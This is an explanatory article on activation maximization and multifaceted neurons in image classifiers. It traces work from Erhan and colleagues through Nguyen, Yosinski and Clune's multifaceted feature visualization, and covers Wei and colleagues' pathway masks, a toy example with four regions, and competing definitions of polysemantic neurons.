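# Multifaceted neurons and activation maximization: separating the feature types that one image mixes

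## Neurons, facets and images made by optimization

Activation maximization is a technique for studying what a single neuron in an artificial neural network responds to. A researcher picks a neuron, starts from an image that is often random noise, and has a computer gradually change the pixels so that the neuron's output, its activation, keeps rising. The finished image serves as a picture of what the neuron detects, and using such pictures is called feature visualization. The technique works poorly for neurons that respond to several quite different kinds of image. A neuron that scores the category "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park, and it is hard to see how a single picture could show both.

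The idea has a precedent in brain research. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the technique, opens with experiments from the 1950s in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from cells in its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. An image that makes a cell fire strongly is called its preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel could only test images they had already prepared, but a researcher studying an artificial network can use its internal values to calculate which change to an image would make a neuron fire more.

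### The network and its neurons

The early work on this problem dealt with image classifiers. A classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Between the image and the scores are layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous layer's output. Each of these numbers is the activation of one neuron, or unit. Weights determine how strongly each neuron affects those in the next layer, and training adjusts them until the scores match the labels on a large collection of photographs.

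In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied a typical image classifier, a close copy of the 2012 network AlexNet. It was trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its accuracy is good but not excellent, since the right label is missing from its five highest-scoring categories for 20.1% of photographs.

The network has eight layers. The first five are convolutional, which means that each applies the same small filters at every position of its input. The grid of results from one filter is called a channel. The fifth layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions, or about 43,000 neurons, each of which depends on only a patch of the image. Layers six and seven are fully connected. Each has 4,096 neurons, and every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The eighth layer has 1,000 class neurons, one per category.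 The neurons between the input and this last layer are called hidden neurons, and training does not specify what they should respond to.

A layer's activation vector is the list of its activations in order. The seventh layer's vector has 4,096 numbers, which together represent the image at that stage of the network. Two photographs can differ in almost every pixel and still have similar vectors, in which case the later layers will produce similar activations for both.

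### Climbing the gradient

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced and named activation maximization, which means finding the image that most activates a neuron among all images of a fixed overall intensity (formally, a fixed norm). The limit is necessary because a neuron in the first layer adds up the pixels, each multiplied by a weight, so making the image more intense could raise its activation indefinitely. With the limit, the best image for such a neuron is a copy of its weights, drawn as a picture. In higher layers no such formula exists, because the activation depends on the pixels in a complicated, nonlinear way, so one has to search for the image.

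The search begins with a start image x, usually random pixels. The computer passes x through the network and reads off the activation a(x) of the chosen neuron. It then works backwards through the layers (backpropagation, the same calculation that serves in training) to obtain the gradient. This is a number for each pixel value that gives the direction and the rate at which the activation would change if that value rose slightly. Next it moves all the pixels a small step along the gradient:

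x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here ε is the step size, which the researcher chooses by trial and error. The computer repeats the cycle until the activation passes a threshold or stops growing, or until it has taken a set number of steps. The cycle changes the image and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of training. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the same update rule.

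Gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum instead of the highest possible activation, and which maximum it reaches may depend on the starting point. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starts for each neuron, on networks trained with handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and with patches of natural images of 12 by 12. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, as though each neuron had a single maximum. If this were true in general, one image per neuron would be enough. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the search no longer settled on one maximum, and they suspected that their first results depended on how simple the small images were.

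The larger classifiers brought a worse problem. In Nguyen and colleagues' survey, running the plain update rule on the class neuron for "bell pepper" produces fine-grained noise that the network labels "bell pepper" but in which no person would see a pepper. Part of the reason is the number of possible images. An input of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours has about 155,000 values, and natural-looking pictures are a tiny fraction of the images these can form. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that networks behave almost linearly over small changes. If every pixel value shifts imperceptibly in the direction that raises the activation, the 155,000 small effects add up to a large rise, even if the image contains no pepper. The network's architecture also seems to contribute. According to *Feature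 Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though this doesn't fully explain the noise.

The usual remedy is to add a second term to the objective:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

The regularizer R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a natural image, for instance when neighbouring pixels differ wildly. Argmax means "the x for which the bracket is largest", so x* is the image with the best balance of high activation and low penalty. In practice, many researchers replace the penalty with an operation, such as a slight blur, applied between gradient steps. Either way, the image depends on both the neuron and an assumption about natural images (the image prior), and it isn't always obvious which of them a given detail came from.

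One also has to choose a(x), the quantity to maximize. For a hidden layer, it can be the activation at one position or the sum over a whole channel; most of the images in *Feature Visualization* use the channel. For a class neuron, it can be the raw score or the probability that the network computes from all 1,000 scores. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes, which leaves little trace of the target class in the image. The raw score does not depend on the other classes, so an image optimized for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" neuron strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike, and may not show what is particular to either neuron.

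### Photographs as the alternative

Running a large set of photographs through the network and picking out those that activate a neuron most is a much simpler way to investigate what it responds to than optimizing an image. Researchers do this routinely, commonly with the top nine, and the photographs need no regularizer to be recognizable.

A photograph, however, contains many things, so if a neuron responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that picture alone whether the bird or the branch caused the response. An optimized image in principle contains only what raises the activation, plus whatever the regularizer adds, so it can separate the cause from things that often appear with it. The dataset may also lack the most informative images.

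The top nine photographs can also mislead by omitting something else the channel responds to, which matters more for facets. Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that shows a network's activations live as it processes a webcam feed. One channel in the fifth layer responded most strongly to dog faces, and none of its top nine photographs contained a flower. But on the webcam feed, the same channel also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The optimized images showed some hint of this.

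That case supports optimization, but only mildly. Ranked photographs have the advantage that one can look past the top nine to those that excite the neuron moderately, and find variety there. A single run of activation maximization gives one extreme example, which can truly activate the neuron and still show only one of its facets.

### Where the idea of facets came from

A facet is one distinct type of input that strongly activates a neuron. In the 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues use the grocery store neuron as their main example. Photographs in that category show rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and the store front from outside. Bell peppers also vary, since they can be red, yellow or green, and whole or cut open. A class neuron must respond to all such variations within its class to detect it correctly, so class neurons are almost inevitably multifaceted.

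It is less obvious that hidden neurons are multifaceted, and the 2016 paper relies on two earlier observations. One comes from the same webcam tool. Channel 151 of the fifth layer responds to human faces, and the nine photographs that activate it most all show people, but it also fired for a cat's face and for lions. ImageNet has no category for faces, so the channel presumably became a face detector because faces help tell other categories apart.

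The other comes from the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors were using electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to locate the source of their seizures. The team recorded 993 units, some of them single cells and some small groups of cells that the electrode could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to the same person, landmark, animal or object across very different pictures. One cell responded to a set of images with no visual feature common to all of them: photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her costumed as Catwoman (but not other images of Catwoman) and her name in letters.

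Quian Quiroga and colleagues were careful not to conclude that this cell responds to only one concept. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The patients saw only about 90 pictures in a session, so finding one that triggers a cell suggests that the cell has other triggers.

### Multifaceted and polysemantic neurons

The Halle Berry cell responds to many kinds of picture that share one meaning. Other neurons respond to things with no evident connection; *Feature Visualization* shows one that is excited by cats, foxes and car bodies. A multifaceted neuron is any neuron with several facets, whether or not they share a meaning. It is also polysemantic if its facets have no evident common meaning.

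The literature does not distinguish consistently between multifaceted and polysemantic neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes polysemantic neurons as those that fire for unrelated features, and cites the 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues as the earliest mention of the phenomenon in machine learning that its authors could find. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, separates the two kinds. It calls a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons "faceted", since all three are cutlery, and one that fires for dice and poetry polysemantic. It acknowledges that this is "currently a subjective definition", because nobody has defined precisely when two things share a meaning.

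It can be hard to tell whether a neuron represents one concept or several, and not only in odd cases. Nguyen and colleagues found a neuron in layer six whose optimized image looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver, and whose top photographs also included whales and sharks. The neuron could be responding to a jumble of unrelated animals and people, or to "something underwater". They offered the second description but left open whether the neuron was truly an amalgam. The answer can also depend on the level of description. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) formally define a polysemantic neuron, requiring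 only that the two concepts be distinct and that changing the neuron's activations affect the network's behaviour on both. Taken literally, this definition would make the cutlery neuron polysemantic.

The choice of definition can reverse a finding. Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, calls a neuron multifaceted if the 100 images that activate it most come from many categories, and reports that such neurons are more common in the lower layers. Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in the two lowest layers and increasingly diverse ones higher up. Both findings can be true, because a neuron that detects a slanted edge will fire for edges in photographs of nearly every category. It therefore counts as multifaceted under Sadeghi's definition, although the edges look much the same.

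Clustering is one way to look for facets without deciding such questions first. Clustering procedures sort items, here usually the activation vectors of the images that excite a neuron, into groups whose members lie close together. Each group is a candidate facet, and the 2016 method starts a separate optimization from each one. Clustering can indicate that the inputs fall into several groups, but a person must judge whether the groups share a meaning. *DUNE* (2026) uses clusters to split the neuron itself into parts, or subunits. The number varies by neuron, from one, which leaves the neuron whole, to eight.

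A sparse autoencoder is used to explain a layer in terms of learned features instead of neurons. It is an additional network that learns to rewrite the layer's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one concept where the neurons did not. Many of the features are easier to interpret than neurons, but Barez and colleagues caution that many may be illusory or have no causal role in what the network does.

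## Why one optimized image mixes facets or leaves some out

Mixed images appeared as soon as researchers applied activation maximization to ImageNet classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) optimized images for class neurons with a single regularizer, a penalty on the sum of the squared pixel values. They noted that one image captured different aspects of a class's appearance, but did not treat this as a problem. They also started every search from the same neutral image instead of random noise, so repeating a search would have produced the same result.

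In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) described a single optimized image as a composite of several templates for the class, and they set out to draw the templates separately. They called these templates "styles", which for a class neuron means much the same as facets. As far as Nguyen and colleagues knew in 2016, this was the first method to visualize different facets of a neuron.

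### Pathways through the last layers

Wei and colleagues looked for the cause in the fully connected layers, between the convolutional layers and the class scores. Each neuron in layers six and seven adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not (a rule called ReLU). A neuron that outputs zero is off. A tiny change to the image normally leaves it at zero, so no gradient passes through it. For any given image, each layer therefore has a mask, a list with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. With these masks, the gradient of a class neuron's score s is a product:

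∂s/∂x = w₈ · m₇ W₇ · m₆ W₆ · m₅ · ∂Φ/∂x

The formula follows the backward pass from left to right. The weights are w₈ between layer seven and the class neuron, W₇ between layers six and seven, and W₆ between the convolutional layers and layer six. The masks are m₇, m₆ and m₅. Φ is the final output of the convolutional layers, a grid of 6 by 6 positions with 256 channels, and the last factor is the rate at which Φ changes with the pixels.

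Multiplying this out gives a sum over about 155 billion routes. Each route runs from the class neuron through one neuron in layer seven and one in layer six to one value in the grid. A zero anywhere along a route removes it from the sum. Wei and colleagues use the term "neural pathway" for a group of neurons that together represent one version of the class.

Ordinary activation maximization does not restrict which neurons may turn on. Suppose that some neurons in layer seven respond to whole oranges and others to cut ones, and that both groups have positive weights to the "orange" neuron. The gradient then contains terms for both groups, so each step changes the pixels to raise both. Layer six also takes input from all 36 positions in the grid, so parts of an orange can raise the score almost anywhere in the image. According to Wei and colleagues, the result is a composite of object parts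 of different styles in all places. They attribute this to the method using all the weights in the two layers. That is slightly simplified, because neurons that are off at a given step contribute nothing to it, though any of them can turn on later as the image changes.

The class neuron doesn't prevent such mixing, because its score is a weighted sum of layer seven's activations. In a blend (1 − α)f₁ + αf₂ of two activation vectors, with α between 0 and 1, each class's score is the same blend of its scores for f₁ and f₂. If f₁ comes from a photograph of a whole orange, f₂ comes from one of a cut orange, and "orange" is the top-scoring class for both, it is also the top-scoring class for the blend. Wei and colleagues picture the vectors of a class as a cone that contains all the blends of its members.

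This explains why the network still classifies a mixture as an orange, but not why a mixture would score highest. The blend's "orange" score lies between the scores of f₁ and f₂, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. A mixture scores higher than both only if one image can excite both groups of neurons at close to full strength, which would give a vector more like f₁ + f₂. Whether any image can do that depends on the earlier layers, which the argument leaves out.

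### Masks for places and masks for styles

If too many open pathways cause the mixing, closing some of them should reduce it. Wei and colleagues closed some by adding a second, fixed mask to the one the image produces, so that a neuron contributes only if both masks have a 1 for it.

A mask on the grid (m₅) restricts the search to a small block of positions, which shows what the class neuron responds to in that part of the image. For "terrier", the search produced much the same dog's head everywhere. For "monastery", it produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom. These features occupy different places in one kind of picture, and an image that combined them correctly would simply show a monastery.

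To separate the styles within a class, Wei and colleagues used a mask on layer seven (m₇). They collected the layer's activation vectors for training photographs of the class and grouped them by non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each vector as a sum of a few shared patterns in non-negative amounts. They treated each pattern as a style. For each style, they ran activation maximization on the class neuron again, leaving on only the layer-seven neurons that belong to the pattern. Their main examples are "orange" and "pool table", with two styles each, and they show photographs next to the optimized image for every style. In other classes, the styles differed in scale, colour, condition or content.

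Some evidence suggests that the groups are more than an artefact of the procedure. Wei and colleagues applied the same factorization to 180 photographs of tomatoes, drawn equally from six labelled conditions: ripe, unripe, fresh, mouldy, diced and sliced. The procedure did not use the labels, yet one of the six resulting patterns ranked the tomatoes roughly by how cut up they were, and another by how edible they were. However, they describe only these two patterns, and they tested real photographs, not optimized images.

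The evidence for the optimized images is visual, since readers can compare each one with the photographs beside it and judge whether they show the same style. The paper's only error figures are for its patch prior, a regularizer that keeps small patches of the image close to patches of real photographs, and they come from a different task, reconstructing a photograph from its activations. Wei and colleagues did not report how strongly the images for each style excite the class neuron once the extra mask is removed. That figure would have been useful because the mask alters the network, and the best image for the altered network may not excite the neuron strongly in the original.

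Another result from Wei and colleagues makes it harder to conclude that the grouping of photographs found the right versions of a class. During training, the network used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in layers six and seven at each step. Wei and colleagues imitated this by optimizing images under different random masks, each from two random starts. The choice of mask changed the object's pose, species, layout or scale, while the choice of start had less effect on the style. Restricting which neurons are active therefore produces variety even when the neurons left on do not correspond to any group of photographs. This fits the idea that many versions of a class coexist in the fully connected layers.

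The method also has more than one version. The version with the mask maximizes the class neuron's score in a network with some connections closed. On the page for their *mNeuron* software, Wei, Zhou and colleagues instead describe picking the most active hidden neurons of each pattern and optimizing the image for their total activation. The resulting image shows less directly what the class neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* summarizes the work as optimizing for the centres of clusters.

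### A toy example with four regions

The pathway account shows how an image can come to contain cues from several facets. It doesn't settle whether the neuron responds more strongly to the mixture than to one facet alone, and an invented example may help here. Suppose that an image has just four regions, and that each can take any colour between green and red. A region's redness r runs from 0 (pure green) to 1 (pure red), and its greenness is 1 − r. Consider three possible neurons, all of which respond to both colours:

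- A region-by-region neuron takes the stronger colour in each region and adds up the four values.
- An either-or neuron adds up the redness of all four regions, does the same for the greenness, and outputs the larger total.
- A both-colours neuron adds the redness of the reddest region to the greenness of the greenest one.

| Neuron | Score with all regions the same colour | Score with three of one, one of the other | Score with two of each | Search from random colours |
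|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-by-region | 4 | 4 | 4 | mixed in 7 of 8 runs |
| Either-or | 4 | 3 | 2 | always a single colour |
| Both-colours | 1 | 2 | 2 | always mixed |

For the region-by-region neuron, gradient ascent pushes each region further toward the colour it is already closer to. A region that starts at r = 0.6 turns red and one that starts at 0.4 turns green, regardless of the other regions. Of the 16 equally likely results, only two have a single colour, so a random start leads to a pure image with probability 1/8. The other runs end in mixtures that score no higher. Nguyen and colleagues suggested something similar, that different areas of the image may develop into fragments of different facets if nothing specifies the facet.

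With the either-or neuron, the two colours compete. If the total redness starts above 2, every region turns red, and if it starts below 2, every region turns green. Each run gives a clean picture with the maximum score of 4, but you can't tell from the red picture that an all-green one would also score 4. Some class neurons seem to behave like this. When Nguyen and colleagues started the search from blends of two photographs, it usually ended at one facet or the other.

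For the both-colours neuron, the search turns the reddest region fully red and the greenest fully green. The other two regions keep their starting colours because they do not affect the score. A single-colour image scores half as much as the mixture, so a method restricted to single-colour images would misrepresent this neuron.

Real networks have the structure needed for such a neuron. A neuron's input, before the ReLU, is exactly a sum of contributions from the neurons in the previous layer. *DUNE* uses this fact to divide the sum into parts that depend mainly on different groups of those neurons. If one image can increase several parts at once, a mixture of their features activates the neuron most. If each part requires the whole image, as a shop front and a close-up of fruit presumably do, the parts compete for the same pixels, and the neuron comes closer to responding to one feature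 or the other than to a mixture.

### Telling an accident from a fact about the neuron

An image with two red regions and two green ones could come from either the region-by-region neuron or the both-colours neuron. With the region-by-region neuron, the search reached this mixture by chance and could just as well have ended in a single-colour image. The both-colours neuron responds most strongly to the mixture, so the mixing is a property of the neuron itself.

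To test whether the neuron needs the mixture, one can compare its scores for a pure red image, a pure green one and the mixture. If the pure images score as high as the mixture, the mixing was an accident. Changing only the search can also help. *Feature Visualization* points out that rescaling the gradient, for instance so that fine detail grows more slowly, changes which maximum the search reaches but doesn't move the maxima. If the search then reaches a pure image with an equally high score, the neuron did not need the mixture.

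Published examples often lack this comparison. For instance, the webcam test by Yosinski and colleagues confirmed the hint of flowers in the optimized images of their dog-face channel, but it didn't show whether a dog's face with flowers activates the channel more than a dog's face alone.

The same uncertainty affects images that show one object in pieces. Optimizing for "bell pepper" tends to produce several segments of pepper scattered over the image. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network learned what a whole pepper looks like or only local cues such as shiny green skin. They add that the optimization may cause the scattering, since adding another local cue is an easier way to raise the activation than coordinating pixels across the whole image.

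### What agreement between random starts can show

Repeating the search from different starting points is an easy way to look for missing facets, but it may not find them. Erhan and colleagues searched from nine starting points per neuron, and most of the results agreed. They concluded that either they had been "consistently lucky" or these neurons tend to have a single dominant maximum.

In the toy example, nine random starts for an either-or neuron with evenly matched colours would all end in the same colour only once in 256 tries. Agreement among nine starts is therefore good evidence against two evenly matched facets. It is much weaker evidence against an uneven pair, because if 90% of starts lead to red, all nine will miss green about 39% of the time. Agreement also does not imply a single facet, because a both-colours neuron gives a mixture from every start. Some hidden neurons in the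 2016 study produced the same hybrid from very different start images.

Erhan and colleagues' networks were also an easy case because they were trained without labels, so no class neuron had to respond to both shop fronts and fruit. Yosinski and colleagues studied a larger classifier, using four random starts per channel. The results varied more in higher layers, with a large jump between layers five and six. However, they had picked the examples by hand to show this diversity, so the examples are only suggestive evidence of a trend. The later survey by Nguyen and colleagues still reports that different random starts often converge to similar images.

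Optimization can often produce the same image even when a neuron responds strongly to a whole range of images. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a model of a complex cell, a type of cell in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation, wherever the light and dark bands fall. In the model, one position of the bands gives the highest activation, but every other position gives more than 80% of it. When Cadena and colleagues optimized six images from random noise, four of them ended at that one best position. A single run would most likely produce one patch of stripes, which is also what it would produce for a simple cell, a type that responds only when the bands are in the right place.

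## Multifaceted Feature Visualization: one image for each cluster of photographs

Activation maximization often produces the same picture from different random starting images, so repeating the search is an unreliable way to find a neuron's other facets. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues instead sort the photographs of a class into groups, average a few photographs from each group, and start a separate search from each average. They leave the network intact, whereas Wei and colleagues had to switch off part of layer seven.

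If a class neuron behaves like the either-or neuron in the toy example, starting the optimization from the average of several red pepper photographs should produce a red pepper, and starting from an average of green ones should produce a green pepper.

### Ten starting images for "bell pepper"

ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers. Nguyen and colleagues first run all of them through the network and record the activation vector of layer seven for each.

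Principal component analysis (PCA) then shortens each vector from 4,096 numbers to 50. PCA finds the direction in which the 1,300 vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The 50 numbers are a photograph's position along each of the first 50 directions, and PCA discards variation along the others.

Next comes t-SNE, a technique for drawing a flat map of points that have many coordinates. It converts the distances d between the photographs' vectors into shares. For photograph i, the share of photograph j is

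p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σ²ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σ²ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all photographs except i. Near neighbours get large shares and distant photographs get almost nothing. The procedure sets the width σᵢ separately for each photograph, according to a number called the perplexity, which Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, describe as a guess about how many close neighbours each point has. Then t-SNE moves 1,300 dots around on a plane until shares calculated from the distances on the map match the original ones as well as possible. Photographs that were close neighbours should end up side by side.

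The fourth step divides the map into ten clusters by k-means. K-means places ten centres on the map, assigns every dot to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its dots, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. For each cluster, Nguyen and colleagues take the 15 photographs nearest the centre and average them pixel by pixel. Fifteen photographs that each show one red pepper on white would presumably give a reddish blur in the middle of a pale field. Each of the ten average images is the starting point for one run of activation maximization on the "bell pepper" neuron, with regularizers that smooth the image and shift it at random.

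Averaging 15 photographs per cluster worked best of the numbers they tried, which also included 1, 50, 100 and 200, though they don't show the comparison. An average cluster has only 130 photographs, so averaging 200 would usually have included photographs from other clusters. With 15 per cluster, the ten starting images use 150 photographs in all. The other 1,150 or so affect the result only by helping to shape the map and place the centres.

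The method does not use the "bell pepper" neuron until the last step. People chose the photographs when they labelled ImageNet, and the method groups them by their layer-seven vectors, so each cluster is a kind of bell pepper photograph as layer seven represents it. A cluster is a facet of the neuron only if its photographs also activate the neuron strongly, and the first five steps do not measure that activation.

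### Peppers, shop fronts and fruit

For bell peppers, Nguyen and colleagues print the map with all ten optimized images around it. One image shows a single red pepper on a white background and another shows several red peppers. Others show yellow peppers, and green ones on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. The seventh cluster contains stuffed peppers, but its image does not properly show one.

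Other classes have facets that differ more. "Movie theater" gives rows of seats facing a stage and the outside of the building by day and by night. "Restaurant" gives whole rooms and close-ups of plates of food. "Bow tie" gives a tie on a white background, one person wearing a tie, two people wearing ties, and cats wearing them. Wei and colleagues had shown two styles of "pool table"; the 2016 paper shows close-ups of balls on green felt, a table on a white background, and tables in dark rooms.

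For "movie theater", "bow tie" and two other classes, the photograph printed with each optimized image is the cluster member that most resembles it, so the match looks better than it would with a typical member. Many of the further examples are also hand-picked. The bell pepper figure is better evidence because it includes every cluster, even the one that failed.

The paper reports a somewhat surprising result for the "grocery store" neuron. After the neuron's activation was maximized from several starts, the network classified the finished images. It labeled two of them "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. The paper's explanation is that many training photographs labeled "grocery store" show little besides rows of apples or artichokes, so the network may have learned to give a high probability to both the shop and the produce. A classifier can do this without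 losing accuracy on the usual test, which accepts the right label anywhere in the top five.

The optimization doesn't correct for this, because it raises the "grocery store" score without penalizing a rise in the "fig" score. Nguyen and colleagues are confident that a search without regularizers would have made "grocery store" the top score, since unnatural pixels can easily push a network to almost any output. The regularizers and the starting image kept the result close to a natural picture of fruit. This supports the idea that rows of fruit are a real facet of the neuron, but someone who saw only the fig image would be unlikely to guess which neuron it came from.

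### Starting between two photographs

An average of two different facets would be an obvious place to look for mixed images. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues picked two random photographs of the same class from different clusters, A and B, and made eight blends of them:

x₀ = (1 − α)A + αB, with α = 1/9, 2/9, …, 8/9

They ran activation maximization from each blend and from the two originals. For "ostrich", A showed large heads against a blue sky and B showed distant ostriches on a grassy plain. Each search produced one kind of scene or the other, never a combination.

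The "fishing reel" series, between a fisherman by the water and a fish on grass, was less regular. Most starting images again led to one scene or the other. At the fisherman's end, however, the first two results were close-ups of a reel, which was in neither photograph, and the fisherman appeared only from the third image on. Nguyen and colleagues could not explain why. At the other end, the search added more fish rather than reels, although it was maximizing the "fishing reel" neuron. This suggests the neuron also responds to fish, presumably because they so often appear in photographs with reels.

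With "bell pepper", neither original survived. The two photographs showed a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one, and the searches produced what looked like a whole pepper with inconsistent colouring. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- Stuffed and whole peppers share so much, such as colour and shiny skin, that the start was too weak to hold the search to the stuffed kind.
- The network never learned to connect the stuffing with bell peppers.
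- Whole peppers are much more common in training, so a wider range of starting images leads to them.

If the second explanation is right, stuffed peppers are a kind of photograph but not a facet of the neuron, and the method has correctly left them out. If the first or third is right, the neuron may respond well to stuffing, and the method has missed a facet. Comparing the neuron's activation for photographs of stuffed peppers with the stuffing visible and with it covered would help to decide between these possibilities.

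The three published series suggest that these class neurons are closer to the either-or neuron than to the both-colours neuron, for which every start leads to a mixture. They are weaker evidence about whether the class neurons resemble the region-by-region neuron. A blend contains both photographs in the same proportion everywhere, so even with a neuron that treats each region separately, the image could turn into the stronger photograph throughout. A harder test would have used a start whose left half came from one photograph and whose right half came from the other.

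### What the starting image contributes

A search that starts from an average of red pepper photographs and ends with a red pepper may only have sharpened the starting image. Nguyen and colleagues consider two explanations for why averaged photographs help. The average may supply a general layout of colours that the optimization fills in, or it may retain faint, translucent copies of the 15 photographs, one or more of which the optimization recovers.

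Several results favour the first account. Even when the search began from a single unaltered photograph of ostriches, it redrew the birds completely and changed their number. A cheeseburger and a milk can came out smaller than the outlines in their starting images. The milk can's starting image had a blurry brown surface, and the finished image shows a can standing on a table. Nguyen and colleagues say such observations are not conclusive.

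The first account still leaves a difficulty with the bell peppers, because their images differ mostly in colour, number and background. If the neuron responded equally to peppers of any colour, the gradient would not change the colour, and each search would keep its starting colour. The red, yellow and green images would correctly show that the neuron responds to all three colours, but not that it has learned anything about them. The same goes for the "fishing reel" images, several of which differ mainly in whether the background is white, dark, ocean blue or forest green.

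The test on the "ostrich" neuron provides the best evidence that the starting image doesn't determine the result. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 images not used in training. According to the workshop version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 that activated the neuron most. These included leopards and lizards, and one cluster was mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes. The search still produced ostriches when it started from the average of that cluster, or from that of a cluster of other birds.

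They describe the photographs as an odd assortment, but the validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so at least 950 of the 1,000 had to show something other than an ostrich. It is more telling that they usually found at least one photograph from another class among a class neuron's top nine, even though 50 correct ones were available.

So optimizing for the neuron can move the image away from the wrong animal, but when the starting image already shows the right class, the result tends to keep its colours and general scene. This makes the method better at showing what kind of object a class neuron detects than at showing which variations of that object matter. Exchanging the colours of two starting images, or using the same starting image for several neurons, could help separate the neuron's influence from the starting image's. The paper compares the finished images visually, but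 it would also be useful to compare how strongly they activate the neuron, since an image that barely activates it is weak evidence of a facet.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why anyone should optimize images when the photographs are already in clusters. They argue that sorted photographs don't reveal what the neuron has learned about the class, whereas an optimized image can indicate what it has learned and what it ignores. Their example of something ignored is the stuffed pepper, though it is only a possible example, given the other two explanations.

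*Feature Visualization* later credited the approach with "limited success", and in their 2019 survey Nguyen and colleagues used the same words about a group of methods for obtaining diverse images, including their own. They added that these methods require choosing extra settings. Cadena and colleagues pointed out that the objective does not reward diversity. The ten searches run independently, and each only maximizes the activation, so they can end at the same image.

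### Hidden neurons and the effect of depth

A hidden neuron has no labelled class from which to take photographs, so Nguyen and colleagues use the 1,000 validation images that activate it most. For neurons that depend on only part of an image, they use the relevant patches. They also tried between 25 and 150 images and saw no improvement. They cluster using the activations of the neuron's own layer instead of layer seven. For a convolutional neuron, these are the activations of all channels at the neuron's position, or 384 numbers in layer three.

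The images show no noticeable facets in layers one and two. In layer three, the facets differ slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In higher layers, they differ first in the number of objects and then also in the type of scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches in the distance. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the higher layers' tolerance of larger changes in the input. The lack of facets is unsurprising in layer one, because among patches of equal intensity, those that excite a neuron there most must all resemble its weights.

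The trend is less clear in the fully connected hidden layers, where neurons respond to very varied photographs but their optimized images often don't vary. For one neuron in layer six, starts showing a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog, and the turtle-and-diver neuron gave nearly the same image from every start. Nguyen and colleagues tried a penalty for moving too far from the start's activation vector, but it brought no improvement in preliminary trials. In layer eight, the images vary again, though within one class. The claim that facets increase with depth therefore fits the photographs better than the optimized images. It also rests on neurons that Nguyen and colleagues picked by hand to show diverse facets, with four images for each.

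The opposite trend that Sadeghi reported comes from VGG16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, and from counting the ImageNet classes among each neuron's top 100 photographs. The score for being multifaceted is

MF = flatness / sparsity

Flatness is based on entropy, a standard measure of spread, and rises as the photographs spread more evenly over the classes. Sparsity is the Gini index, and rises as the photographs concentrate in a few classes. With 100 photographs and 1,000 classes, the score cannot exceed about 0.65 if one scales the entropy by the number of classes. Sadeghi's highest score was 0.63 and the mean was 0.53, so for some neurons nearly every photograph would have come from a different class.

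Sadeghi looked only at convolutional layers, but the formula can be applied to any neuron, including the "bell pepper" neuron. If all of that neuron's top 100 photographs show peppers, it gets the lowest possible score, even though Nguyen and colleagues obtained a set of different images from it. The slanted-edge detector is the opposite case, because it is multifaceted only by Sadeghi's definition.

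Sadeghi argues that patches from different classes should generally look notably different, which would bring the definitions together. Edges are an exception, and they are common in lower layers. Sadeghi also split each neuron's top patches into eight basic patterns and proposed treating the neuron as single-faceted if the patterns look alike. This criterion is closer to the 2016 one, but the trend with depth comes from the class counts.

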